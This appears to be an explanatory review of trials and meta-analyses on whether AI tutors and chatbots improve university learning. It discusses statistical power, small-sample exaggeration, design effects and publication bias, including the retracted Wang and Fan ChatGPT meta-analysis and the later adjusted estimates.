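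The two trials may not be independent. Both tested a tutor that retrieves course materials, in person and online, and measured much the same outcomes. *GenAI tutors in higher education* describes another experiment in a principles of marketing course as part of a series of studies. If the reports share students, counting them as separate failures would overstate the evidence. Their summaries also omit the language model, the term and whether students took the final test without AI.

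### Homework and exams in a proof course

In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University describe a trial in an introductory discrete mathematics course. Of the 308 students in the course, 155 volunteered, and 148 remained after the withdrawal deadline. The paper gives no dates, but the researchers call o1 OpenAI's latest model, which suggests late 2024 or early 2025.

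The software let students talk to the Socratic chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, or submit a draft proof to a separate reviewer, which ran on GPT-4o or o1. The reviewer had the correct answer, highlighted the faulty lines and commented on each. It did not allow open conversation, so students couldn't prompt it to reveal the solution.

Half the volunteers, chosen at random, got the software after the first midterm exam, and the other half got it after the second. The two groups can therefore be cleanly compared only during the period between the midterms, which covered two homework assignments and ended with the second exam.

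The group with the software averaged 99.6 percent on the homework, and the control group averaged 96.6 percent. The researchers report this difference as significant (p = 0.030), but their averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.06. Even if the gain is real, it is assisted performance, because students could correct the lines the software highlighted before they handed in their work. The groups didn't differ significantly on the second midterm. With 148 students, the margin of error is about 0.3 SD, so the comparison could have missed a useful benefit, but a few weeks of access clearly didn't produce a large average improvement.

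Both groups had the software by the time of the later exams, so those exams can't settle the matter. For that period, the researchers looked at how much each student used the software, and the results differ for its two parts. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm. A student one standard deviation above average in chatbot use scored 0.36 SD lower. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, homework and the first two midterms, the gap shrank to 0.19 SD. Almost half of the gap thus arose because students who were already struggling asked for more help, and the rest may reflect difficulties that those measures missed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether heavy chatbot use caused students' difficulties or resulted from them.

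Use of the proof reviewer had no clear link to scores on the third midterm. Before the final exam, less confident students used the reviewer more, and heavier use was associated with higher scores. The researchers describe this as a positive effect of the reviewer, but students were not assigned to use it more or less. Those who kept submitting drafts late in the term may have been working harder, and the pattern appeared for only one of the two exams. A real effect would be encouraging, because a reviewer that comments on a student's own attempt leaves the student to do the thinking.

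Nineteen students from the group with early access also gave interviews. Thirteen said the software had improved their understanding, 12 said it had helped them engage more deeply with the course, and 11 said it had left their homework habits largely unchanged. Several liked getting help late at night, and four used the software as a final check on work they had already done. Twelve found its feedback shallower than a teaching assistant's. One said it identified the mistake but not the misconception behind it. Five worried about becoming dependent on it, including one who said, "I actually tend to forget a lot of things."

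Students with early access to the software reported spending 12.1 hours a week on the course before they got it and 7.7 hours afterwards. In the control group, which didn't have it yet, the figure fell from 11.8 to 7.6, so the later part of the course evidently took less time for everyone. Only 81 students answered both surveys, but a large time saving from the software would probably have shown up. One student recalled needing three or four hours just to get a sense of a problem and said that this time had "decreased a lot" with the software, but without a control group, such an account can't separate the software's effect from the general decline.

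### Trials with one or two classes

Some instructors have run semester-long experiments in their own courses. Rojas (2025), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, allowed AI in one section and taught students how to use it, and prohibited it in another. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* reports no advantage for the AI section on supervised exams or final grades, but students in that section scored higher on in-class quizzes and reported more confidence and engagement.

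The section without AI also received study strategies that didn't involve AI, which is a fairer comparison than no advice. But it met in the morning, so participation could have differed because its students were sleepier or because different students chose an early class. The study also compared only two sections, which is too few to show that exam results would be equal in other classes.

In the semester-long CodeTutor study, students with the assistant improved their final scores more than students without it. But Lyu, one of the researchers, told the news service of William & Mary, where the study took place, that "we actually don't know if they learned those things".

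Li and colleagues cite another trial, by Nie and colleagues (2025), in a very large online coding class. Offering students a language-model chat reduced their engagement but may have raised the exam scores of those who used it. The exam benefit is less certain because students chose whether to use the chat. This trial is the closest parallel to Maryland, and it is a reason not to dismiss the idea that an offer can affect people who decline it.

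### Keeping students interested

Few of these trials measure novelty directly, which would require researchers to follow the same students' use week by week, and preferably into a second course. Even the analysis across 19 universities included only three classes that were in their second or third term with AI.

The evidence suggests that many students try an assistant and then stop using it until they need something. At Maryland, use clustered around exam dates. Li and colleagues interviewed all 25 instructors who had introduced AI, and 13 described uneven use. "Some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once," said one. Another found that students ignored the tool unless using it earned bonus points or was required, and a third instructor saw use rise as deadlines approached. Asking many questions just before an exam may still be useful, but it isn't the regular practice that instructors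 had in mind.

Students' ratings were much more positive. In the AI classes, 16 times as many students said the tools had improved the course as said they had worsened it. However, only 2,019 of the 4,898 students answered the survey, and those who had never opened a tool had little reason to. The most common suggestion was to use AI more regularly, for instance with a checkpoint after every unit. About 9 percent of the students who made suggestions wanted less AI.

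Alternatively, the software can contact the students. *Let's Chat*, by Meyer, Page and colleagues, tested a chatbot that sent messages to undergraduates in large courses. It was not a language model and did not generate its own text. The messages raised final grades and led more students to use support such as tutoring. Some of that benefit presumably came from students who would never have sought out a chatbot.

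## How much can a small cohort show?

Most instructors who test an assistant have only their own students, perhaps 30 to 100. Most university trials that found a gain with a few hundred students or more measured one of 0.2 to 0.3 SD. A single class is usually too small to detect a gain of that size, and if a study that small does find a statistically significant gain, its estimate is probably too high.

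### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size.

Suppose a trial has *n* students in each of two groups and measures scores in standard deviations (SD). Chance makes each group's average vary with a standard deviation of √(1/*n*). The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), called the standard error. With 30 students per group, the standard error is 0.26 SD, so two groups that learned the same amount could easily score a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

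By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5 percent of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would land below the line. For 80 percent of them to clear it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The two figures add up to 2.8, so

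smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/*n*).

Turning this around gives the number of students a trial needs.

| True effect | Students per group | Students in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 784 |
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 350 |
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 126 |
| 0.8 SD | 25 | 50 |

Chen and Leitch wrote that 26 students per group would give their reading trial 80 percent power to detect a "moderate effect size". By Jacob Cohen's usual benchmarks, 0.5 SD is a medium effect and 0.8 SD a large one. According to the formula, a trial with 26 per group has 80 percent power only if the effect is at least 0.78 SD, which is about the size of a large effect. The trial's chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD was a little over 40 percent, and would have been just under 50 percent even with all 60 volunteers. An exact calculation shows that 26 per group are needed to detect an effect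 of 0.8 SD, so perhaps they looked up the figure for a large effect by mistake.

Planning for a true effect of 0.5 SD would also have been optimistic. Kraft (2020) argues in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* that effects Cohen would call small are large compared with what most programmes achieve. Kraft notes that Cohen's benchmarks rest on a handful of tightly controlled psychology experiments from the 1960s. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that the median effect in the nearly 750 randomised education trials Kraft examined was 0.1 SD.

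A trial needs more students when some of the treatment group don't use the tool or some of the control group do. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, shows that the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in usage between the groups. If 70 percent of the treatment group and 40 percent of the control group use the tool, the trial needs about 11 times as many students (1 / 0.3²) as it would with full take-up and no contamination. Detecting a 0.5 SD effect of use would then take about 700 students per group instead of 63.

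### Why significant results from small trials are too large

With 30 students per group, an observed difference has to reach about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant (1.96 × 0.26). If the true effect is 0.2 SD, any significant result from a trial of this size will overstate its magnitude.

If 1,000 such trials tested an assistant whose true effect is 0.2 SD, about 118 would show a significant benefit, three a significant harm, and the rest no significant effect. The significant results would average about 0.63 SD in absolute size, more than three times the true effect. Journals tend to prefer significant results, so readers are more likely to see those trials than the other 879.

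Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average factor by which a significant result overstates the true effect the exaggeration ratio. At 80 percent power it is only 1.12, but it becomes a problem once power falls below 50 percent. Below 10 percent, significant results also begin to point in the wrong direction fairly often. Whether a sample is small therefore depends on the size of the effect. Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56 percent of the time, against 48 percent for everyone else. Earlier research suggests that the true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from that study would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time.

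Cheung and Slavin (2016) found the same pattern in school research. Their review, *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, covered 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found effects roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones. Slavin's HuffPost article on the review, *Experiments*, gives averages of 0.38 SD for studies with up to 100 pupils and 0.11 SD for the largest. Chance and selective publication probably don't explain all of the difference, since a researcher can supervise 50 pupils more closely than 3,000.

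Larger AI trials can also overestimate effects when their power is low. The standard error of the immediate result at Middlebury was about 0.12 SD, so Contractor and Reyes had 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.34 SD or more. Low power alone could have made their estimate of 0.28 SD somewhat too high.

Some results are too large for chance to explain. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Chatbots in University Level Dental Education*, a review, describes a trial by Yilmaz and colleagues (2025) with 110 fifth-year dental students in Turkey. Students who got study guides written by ChatGPT-4o after their mistakes improved by 3.6 points on a 15-question test of reading X-rays, compared with 1.3 points in the control group. The 2.3-point difference is about 2 SD, roughly ten times its standard error. The control group's limited feedback is a more likely cause than chance.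 Those students learned only whether each answer was right or wrong, so any decent explanation, from a chatbot or a textbook, might have produced much of the gain.

### What a null result means

Suppose a trial with 30 students per group finds that the assisted students scored 0.10 SD higher, a difference that is not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.10 ± 0.51, or −0.41 to 0.61 SD. That range includes a gain more than twice as large as the one found across 19 universities and a loss larger than the one found at Maryland, so the trial is too small to show that the assistant made no difference.

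With 392 students per group, the same estimate would have a range from −0.04 to 0.24 SD. That result wouldn't be significant either, but it would rule out sizeable harm or a large benefit. J-PAL warns that organisations may use a null result from an underpowered trial to shut down a programme that works. With AI tutors, a university could also make the opposite mistake and treat "no significant harm" among 60 students as permission to offer the tool to everyone.

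### Why thousands of students can be a small sample

The formula assumes that students' scores are independent, but students who share an instructor tend to have similar scores. The within-class correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation in scores that lies between classes. It is 0 if classmates' scores are no more alike than those of randomly chosen students, and 1 if everyone in a class gets the same score.

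For classes of *m* students, the correlation inflates the variance of the result by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation.

Liu and colleagues studied 30 instructors and 2,379 students at Maryland, or about 79 students per instructor. Assuming a within-class correlation of 0.10, the design effect was 1 + 78 × 0.10 = 8.8, which reduces the effective sample to about 270 students. A trial of that size can reliably detect effects of 0.34 SD or larger, whereas one with 2,379 independent students could detect 0.11 SD. The reported loss of 0.29 SD across all courses is therefore smaller than the trial could reliably detect. With a correlation of 0.20, which is plausible for grades that each instructor awards, the effective sample would be about 143.

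More students per class would hardly have helped. If each of the 30 instructors had taught 1,000 students, the trial would have had 30,000 students but an effective sample of only 297. Doubling the number of instructors while keeping the original class size would have doubled the effective sample to about 540.

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative (2019)* shows how common the problem is in schools. The 141 trials included more than 1.2 million pupils, or nearly 8,700 each on average. The mean effect was 0.06 SD, and the confidence intervals were on average 0.30 SD wide. If every trial had included 8,700 independent pupils, the intervals would have been less than 0.1 SD wide. Part of the difference is because some trials were far smaller than average, but much of it probably comes from assigning whole schools or classes rather than individual pupils.

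### Getting more from the same students

Matching reduces chance differences between groups. At Maryland, matching instructors by course kept generously marked subjects from all ending up in the same group. If this removed half of the variation between instructors, the effective sample size would rise from 270 to nearly 500.

Earlier test scores help in a similar way. If scores before the trial correlate at *r* with scores at the end, adjusting for them multiplies the number of students needed by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, that is 0.51, so a trial needs about 32 students per group instead of 63 to detect 0.5 SD. For 26 per group to be enough, Chen and Leitch's first survey would have needed a correlation of about 0.77 with the last, and they don't mention adjusting for it.

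A crossover trial needs even fewer students. If students' scores on the two topics have a correlation of 0.6, 60 students are enough to detect an effect of 0.32 SD, compared with 0.72 SD if the same 60 are split into two separate groups.

Li and colleagues ran one of the largest university trials of AI so far, with 4,768 students in the analysis of learning. Even with earlier terms as a baseline, their class-level estimate of 0.26 SD had a standard error of 0.12 SD, so the trial had 80 percent power only for an effect of about 0.34 SD or larger. They also acknowledge that the trial can't show which kinds of AI tool work best. The instructors' tools fell into 33 types, and the analysis had only 44 classes.

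### Three small medical and dental trials

Three trials from 2023 show how much small studies can appear to disagree. *Enhancing clinical skills in pediatric trainees* (Ba, Zhang and Yi, 2024) reports a test of ChatGPT alongside bedside teaching with interns at Sun Yat-sen University. *Integrating ChatGPT in Orthopedic Education for Medical Undergraduates* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Jinan University. *Evaluation of ChatGPT's Real-Life Implementation in Undergraduate Dental Education* (Kavadella, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with dental students at European University Cyprus.

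| | Ba and colleagues | Gan and colleagues | Kavadella and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 77 | 110 | 70 |
| Version of ChatGPT | 4 | 4 | Mostly 3.5 |
| Data collected | 2023 | April to July 2023 | March 2023 |
| Effect on a test without AI | −0.07 SD | 0.40 SD | 0.52 SD |
| 95 percent range | −0.51 to 0.38 SD | 0.02 to 0.77 SD | 0.05 to 0.99 SD |
| Smallest detectable effect | 0.64 SD | 0.53 SD | 0.67 SD |

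An assistant with a true effect of 0.25 SD could have produced all three results, although only two are statistically significant, because all three ranges include every value from 0.05 to 0.38 SD. Even the difference between the lowest and highest estimates is not significant (p is about 0.08). The trials differ in topic, length and control group, but their results give no good reason to look to those differences to explain the spread in estimates.

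The ranges in the table also treat every student as independent, but two of the trials involved group work. In the Cyprus trial, students formed 17 teams to prepare a slide presentation for their assignment. If teammates' results had a correlation of only 0.10, the p-value would rise to about 0.06. The ChatGPT students also had to record their prompts and check the answers against a textbook. Kavadella and colleagues think this group spent more time on the task, which could account for some of its lead.

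Gan and colleagues report two different averages for the ChatGPT group in their orthopaedics trial, 141.20 correct answers in the abstract and 138.46 in the text. The control group averaged 130.80, and the difference between the groups is significant with the first figure but not with the second. The first is almost certainly right, because the differences for the four types of question add up to 10.40, exactly the gap it implies. Still, in a trial this small, a change of less than three correct answers per student is enough to alter whether the result is significant.

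### Missing students and volunteers

Dropout reduces power because fewer students remain. If Chen and Leitch's trial had lost 29 percent of its students, as Barcaui's did, about 43 would have been left, and the smallest detectable effect would have risen to 0.85 SD.

Uneven dropout is worse, because the groups may no longer be comparable. In the Cyprus study, seven of the 77 students missed the test, and all seven were in the control group. If absence had nothing to do with the group, this would happen only about once in 100 trials. The students didn't know about the test, so they can't have stayed away to avoid it, but a team with a weak presentation may have skipped the session together.

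The missing students could explain some of the difference between the groups, but not all of it. The control group averaged 6.94 out of 10 and the ChatGPT group averaged 7.54. The control group's absentees would have needed to average above 10 to close that gap. But if they had averaged 8, the gap would have shrunk from 0.60 to about 0.40 marks and would no longer have been statistically significant. This check is quick and worth doing for any small trial with missing students.

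When participants volunteer, random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but the result applies to people like those who signed up. Gan and colleagues recruited through announcements in class and excluded anyone who had failed certain earlier exams, so their trial shows little about struggling students. The dental trial avoided relying on volunteers by making the task part of the course for a whole year group, though this was only one year group at one school.

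### Testing many outcomes at once

At a significance threshold of 0.05, a single test of an assistant with no effect has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. With 11 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

Gan and colleagues report 11 comparisons, five from the orthopaedics test and six from the end-of-term exams. Six have p-values below 0.05, but only one, for questions about a patient's case (p = 0.002), is below the threshold of 0.0045 that corrects for making 11 comparisons. Even so, three of the four question types favoured ChatGPT, and the correction is strict because the same students' scores tend to rise and fall together.

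The evidence for a longer-lasting benefit is weaker. Gan and colleagues conclude that students with ChatGPT also did better in other subjects by the end of term, based on significant gains in surgery and in obstetrics and gynaecology. The total across all five exams is a fairer summary, and it was about 0.20 SD higher for the ChatGPT group, with a range from −0.18 to 0.57 SD.

Ba and colleagues found no difference in exam scores, but an assessor who didn't know which group each intern was in also rated them on seven clinical skills as they examined patients. The ChatGPT group received significantly better ratings on four of the skills. After correcting for the eight tests in all, only the difference in overall ability (p = 0.006) remains significant, and only just. The interns trained in groups of three or four, and allowing for even a small correlation within these training groups would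 make that difference non-significant too. The ratings are a reason to run a larger trial of clinical skills, but they don't establish that ChatGPT improves those skills.

Researchers can avoid most of this trouble by naming one main outcome before they collect data and reporting results on the others as hypotheses for later studies.

### How many interviews are enough?

How much a small cohort can show depends on whether researchers want to learn what students experience or how many of them experience it. For the first aim, if a share *p* of students have had an experience and would mention it, the chance of hearing about it at least once in *k* interviews is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

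| Share with the experience | 5 interviews | 15 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |

The five interviews in Chen and Leitch's plan would almost certainly have picked up anything that half of the assisted students experienced, but would more likely than not have missed a problem that affected one in ten. In practice, many researchers continue until several interviews in a row bring up nothing new. The table's figures depend on interviewers picking students at random instead of relying on volunteers.

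Estimating how many students use a tool in a particular way takes a much larger cohort. *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*, based on 15 interviews, reports that 40 percent of students used ChatGPT to write practice exam questions. That is six people, and the 95 percent confidence interval for medical students like them runs from about 20 to 64 percent, so "six of the 15" would have been a better way to report the result. The students' accounts of how they used the tool are still informative, since one clear description is enough to show that a use exists.

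### What small studies do well

A small study is a good way to test the instruments. Kavadella and colleagues tried out their questionnaire on students outside the trial and revised it before using it. A trial run with 20 students can also show that a test is too easy before 800 students take it. The interns' exam was too easy, with both groups averaging 92 percent.

Small studies also reveal failures quickly. A fault that affects one student in ten has a 96 percent chance of affecting at least one student in a group of 30. The dental students didn't need a control group to discover that ChatGPT invented references, supplied dead links, sometimes crashed and couldn't always save a conversation. In the trial by Li and colleagues, one instructor tested AI agents before the term and found their answers too inaccurate. The instructor had no time to fix the agents, so the class didn't use them.

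The third use is planning. A pilot with 60 students can estimate the spread of test scores to within about 18 percent and give a rough idea of take-up and dropout. One or two classes are too few to estimate how much classes differ, so the within-class correlation has to come from past course records. Researchers also shouldn't take the expected effect from the pilot. Gelman and Carlin warn that promising early results are usually too large, and a trial based on one will be too small. For example, if the pilot estimate is 0.6 SD, the sample-size formula gives 44 students per group. A trial of that size has about a 15 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD.

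It is safer to plan a study around the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the tool, and that effect can be very small. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 American middle schools, found that access to Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. To detect a gain of 0.07 SD, a university would need about 3,200 students in each group, even if it could assign students individually.

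## What do reviews that pool the studies find?

Dozens of small trials together might answer a question that one trial with 60 students can't. In a meta-analysis, researchers collect the studies on one question, convert their results to effect sizes and average them. For AI and learning, published averages range from about 0.2 SD, a modest gain, to more than 1 SD, far above what teaching programmes normally achieve. The averages differ more because of which studies were included, and which were never published, than because of how they were calculated.

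### How the averaging works

Precise studies get more weight. The usual weight is 1 / SE², where SE is the study's standard error. The three small trials with medical and dental students from 2023 found effects of −0.07, 0.40 and 0.52 SD, with standard errors of about 0.23, 0.19 and 0.24. Their weights are therefore about 19, 28 and 17, which add up to 64, and the weighted average is

(19 × −0.07 + 28 × 0.40 + 17 × 0.52) / 64 = 0.29 SD.

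The standard error of this average is 1 / √64, or 0.125, so its 95 percent range runs from 0.05 to 0.54 SD.

This calculation assumes that all three trials measured the same true effect, which is unlikely because one covered two weeks on a children's ward and another a slide presentation about radiation. A random-effects meta-analysis instead allows the true effect to differ between studies. It estimates this variation from how much more the results differ than chance alone would explain. Here the estimated spread is about 0.2 SD, and including it leaves the average at 0.29 SD but widens the range to between −0.05 and 0.62 SD, which now includes zero.

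Researchers call this real variation between studies heterogeneity. When there is a lot of it, the average says little about what will happen in the next course. A prediction interval is more useful for that, because it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall:

prediction interval ≈ average ± 1.96 × √(spread² + SE²).

Suppose a large meta-analysis finds an average effect of 0.20 SD, with a standard error of 0.05 and a between-study standard deviation of 0.30. The confidence interval for the average is 0.10 to 0.30 SD, but the prediction interval for the effect in a new setting is −0.40 to 0.80 SD. A university that introduces an assistant could therefore see substantial harm or a very large benefit.

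### What unpublished studies do to the average

Publication bias arises when studies with significant results are more likely to be published. In the earlier example of 1,000 trials with 60 students each and a true effect of 0.20 SD, the 118 trials with a significant gain average 0.63 SD and the rest average 0.14 SD. If journals publish every significant gain and a fifth of the other results, readers will see about 294 trials with an average effect of 0.34 SD and a confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.37 SD. Pooling more trials published this way would narrow the interval without bringing the average closer to 0.20 SD.

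When trials without significant results go unpublished, the small trials in print tend to show larger effects than the big ones, because a small trial needs a large effect to reach significance. Egger's test checks for this pattern, and trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, applied both to its learning results and found no sign of bias, though these methods can easily miss bias in a small pool of studies. The average effect on learning was small, between 0.06 and 0.21 SD depending on which single study the researchers left out.

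### The retracted review of ChatGPT

The best-known meta-analysis in this field no longer stands. In it, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan pooled 51 studies published between November 2022 and February 2025 and reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations, students' perceptions of their learning by 0.456 and higher-order thinking by 0.457. The gain in learning performance would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of about 81 percent of the control group.

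*Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal, published the paper in May 2025. Readers accessed it almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026).

The journal retracted it on April 22, 2026. The notice, as 404 Media quotes it, cites "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The notice doesn't say what the discrepancies were. Wang and Fan had not replied to the journal's messages about the retraction.

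Ilkka Tuomi pointed out that Wang and Fan's search terms matched those of an earlier review by Deng and colleagues, including the spelling mistakes, and that some of the studies came from low-quality and possibly predatory journals. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh doubted that dozens of good studies could have been run, reviewed and published within two and a half years of ChatGPT's release. The short time is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since a one-hour laboratory experiment doesn't take long to run.

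In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked each of the 51 pooled studies. They found a duplicate, a retracted article, a study that didn't compare an experimental group with a control group, and a paper that was itself a meta-analysis. In two other studies, ChatGPT had only helped to prepare the materials, and students never used it. Any of these problems might be among the discrepancies the editor mentioned, but nobody has confirmed this.

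Other reviews also report large averages, so the problem extends beyond Wang and Fan's paper. Deng and colleagues (2025) reported 0.70 SD from 62 studies, and their review includes 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles. Zhang's *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise* reported 1.19 SD from 52 studies. Yeo and Lansford's *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning* (2025) pooled 228 studies of many types of AI and found a correlation of 0.53 with cognitive outcomes, which converts to about 1.25 SD. Lawson and colleagues point out that even the two ChatGPT averages, from Wang and Fan and from Deng and colleagues, would make a general chatbot more effective than software designed only for tutoring if taken at face value.

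### An effect without a known cause

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) give another reason, besides publication bias, to distrust these averages. In *ChatGPT in education*, they argue that even a real difference between the groups in such studies often can't be credited to ChatGPT. They consider a result interpretable only if researchers describe exactly what the students with ChatGPT did, describe what the control group did, and use a test that measures learning. When they checked a subset of the experiments in Deng and colleagues' review, only a small minority met all three conditions.

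Each condition guards against a different error. "Used ChatGPT" can mean that it corrected a student's grammar or that it taught a whole unit, and averaging the two doesn't show the effect of either. If the ChatGPT group got feedback and the control group got none, feedback from any source might have produced the gain. A poor outcome measure can be the most misleading problem. A review that included the Munich programming trial would record an enormous benefit from ChatGPT if it used the exercise marks, but none if it used the unaided test.

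Weidlich and colleagues think the published averages could overstate or understate ChatGPT's benefits, which is reasonable. A well-designed AI tutor could raise scores a good deal, but averaging its results with those of many proofreading tools would dilute the effect.

Lawson and colleagues, who include Weidlich, quantified the problem in their audit. They counted two groups as matched if both had the same general teaching methods, study time and practice with the kind of test used.

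| | Deng and colleagues' pool | Wang and Fan's pool |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons analysed | 63 | 46 |
| Direct test of learning, taken without ChatGPT | 41 | 28 |
| Significant gain with ChatGPT on such a test | 27 | 18 |
| – groups matched | 1 | 2 |
| – groups not matched | 11 | 6 |
| – too little information to tell | 15 | 10 |

In another seven comparisons in the first pool and eight in the second, students could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one of these comparisons, they used it to translate a text while the control group translated by hand.

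The audit doesn't show that poor matching produced the gains. The comparisons that found no difference didn't have matched groups either, and most of them lacked the necessary information. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that the missing details prevent firm conclusions about any link between matching and results. Their standard is also stricter than a university may need. If an assistant supplies feedback that students would otherwise not get, that feedback is part of what the university is paying for. Lawson and colleagues accept such comparisons as long as researchers attribute the results to the whole package and not to ChatGPT alone. This defence doesn't apply to the tests that students took with ChatGPT.

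### Adjusting for the missing studies

František Bartoš and colleagues addressed the other problem, publication bias, in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*. They reanalysed Wang and Fan's results and found that all three effects shrank greatly once they allowed for unpublished studies. The evidence for a benefit disappeared. ChatGPT may still help, but the published studies can't establish whether it does. The adjustment also can't correct flaws in the studies themselves, such as measuring learning with a test that students took while using ChatGPT.

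Bartoš and colleagues' second paper, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), is much broader. It gathers 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, including AI that predates ChatGPT. It uses the results of individual studies because averaging the meta-analyses' overall results would have hidden differences between the studies.

They then used model averaging, which means fitting several statistical models, some of which assume publication bias or a real effect, and giving more weight to those that best predict the data. The adjusted average was 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted one, with a 95 percent range from 0.000 to 0.323 SD. The lower limit is exactly zero probably because some of the models assume that AI has no effect. Studies from before and after 2023 gave similar results, and no subgroup showed a consistent benefit.

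The prediction interval runs from −1.521 to 1.908 SD, which implies that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 SD. If these effects follow a bell curve, about four in ten new studies would have a true effect below zero.

Differences in teaching can hardly explain all of that variation. A loss of 1.5 SD would drop an average student to about the bottom 7 percent of the class, and no trial of an assistant described so far has found a loss close to that size. Some of the variation presumably comes from pooling different kinds of outcomes, and some from mistakes. For example, in a study with 30 students per group, a reviewer who mistakes the standard error of a group's average for the standard deviation of its scores will inflate an effect of 0.2 SD to 1.1 SD.

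Other audits make such mistakes more plausible. Williamson, in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, quotes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who found that none of the meta-analyses he examined gave a valid basis for its claims and that "statistics were misapplied, miscalculated, and misinterpreted". Beyond AI, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the methodological quality of education intervention meta-analyses*, found that reviews of education programmes in general rarely registered their plans in advance or shared their data.

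The adjusted average is uncertain too, because most corrections rely at least partly on the pattern of larger effects in smaller studies, which closer supervision in small trials can also produce.

A second difficulty is mathematical. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, list it among the possible distortions in research on school closures. For an effect size *d* in a trial with *n* students per group,

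SE ≈ √(2/*n* + *d*²/(4*n*)).

With 30 students per group, the standard error is 0.26 when the effect is zero and 0.32 when it is 2 SD. Larger effects thus have larger standard errors even if journals publish everything, so a correction for publication bias can adjust for bias that isn't there. The problem is minor for effects near 0.2 SD but not in a literature with effects as extreme as these.

So 0.196 SD is a better guess than the unadjusted average of about 0.6 SD, but I wouldn't put much weight on its exact value. In a passage that Williamson quotes, Bartoš and colleagues say that a positive effect is plausible in principle but that the existing evidence is too weak to support recommendations on practice or policy.

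### A stricter pool of 14 trials

Reviewers can also deal with weak studies by leaving them out. Contractor and Reyes compared their Middlebury results with those of other experiments from 2023 to 2026 that met seven rules:

1. The researchers assigned students or classes at random.
2. The paper gives an effect size in standard deviations, or enough figures to calculate one.
3. It also gives a standard error or confidence interval, or the figures to work one out.
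4. Students took the test of learning without AI.
5. The control group had no AI and no special alternative, such as a human tutor or prepared hints.
6. At least 50 people took part.
7. The participants were students, not professionals or general online volunteers.

The fourteen studies that qualified had an average effect of 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent range from 0.08 to 0.29 SD. The calculation leaves out the Middlebury experiment itself and counts each study once, even if it reported several results.

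| Review | What it pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 52 studies of generative AI | 1.19 SD |
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 studies of ChatGPT | 0.87 SD |
| Deng and colleagues | 62 studies of ChatGPT | 0.70 SD |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 effects of AI, adjusted for publication bias | 0.20 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 14 randomised studies with unaided tests | 0.19 SD |

The last two figures are similar, but they don't confirm each other, because one is the centre of a very wide spread of results from all kinds of AI and the other comes from a few recent trials of language models. A narrower review of mathematics learning by Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) also found a fairly small effect, 0.31 SD across 15 studies.

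The fourth rule probably lowers the average most, because it excludes performance measured while students had AI help. It admits the Munich trial's unaided test but not its exercise marks. The fifth rule excludes the Harvard physics trial, which compared an AI tutor with an active class, and the English school study that compared a chatbot with note-taking. These comparisons are useful, but they don't show what AI adds when students have no special alternative. The sixth rule allows small studies, and five of the 14 had 110 students or fewer.

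Five of the 14 are school studies: one each from Turkey, China, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and a trial with beginners aged 10 to 17. They supply nearly two-thirds of the roughly 5,300 participants. A rough recalculation for the nine university studies, based on their effects and sample sizes, gives an average of about 0.25 SD (range about 0.07 to 0.43). That average falls to just under 0.2 SD without a trial at Wuhan University, in which dental students with ChatGPT scored 0.67 SD higher on a virtual-reality test of practical skill.

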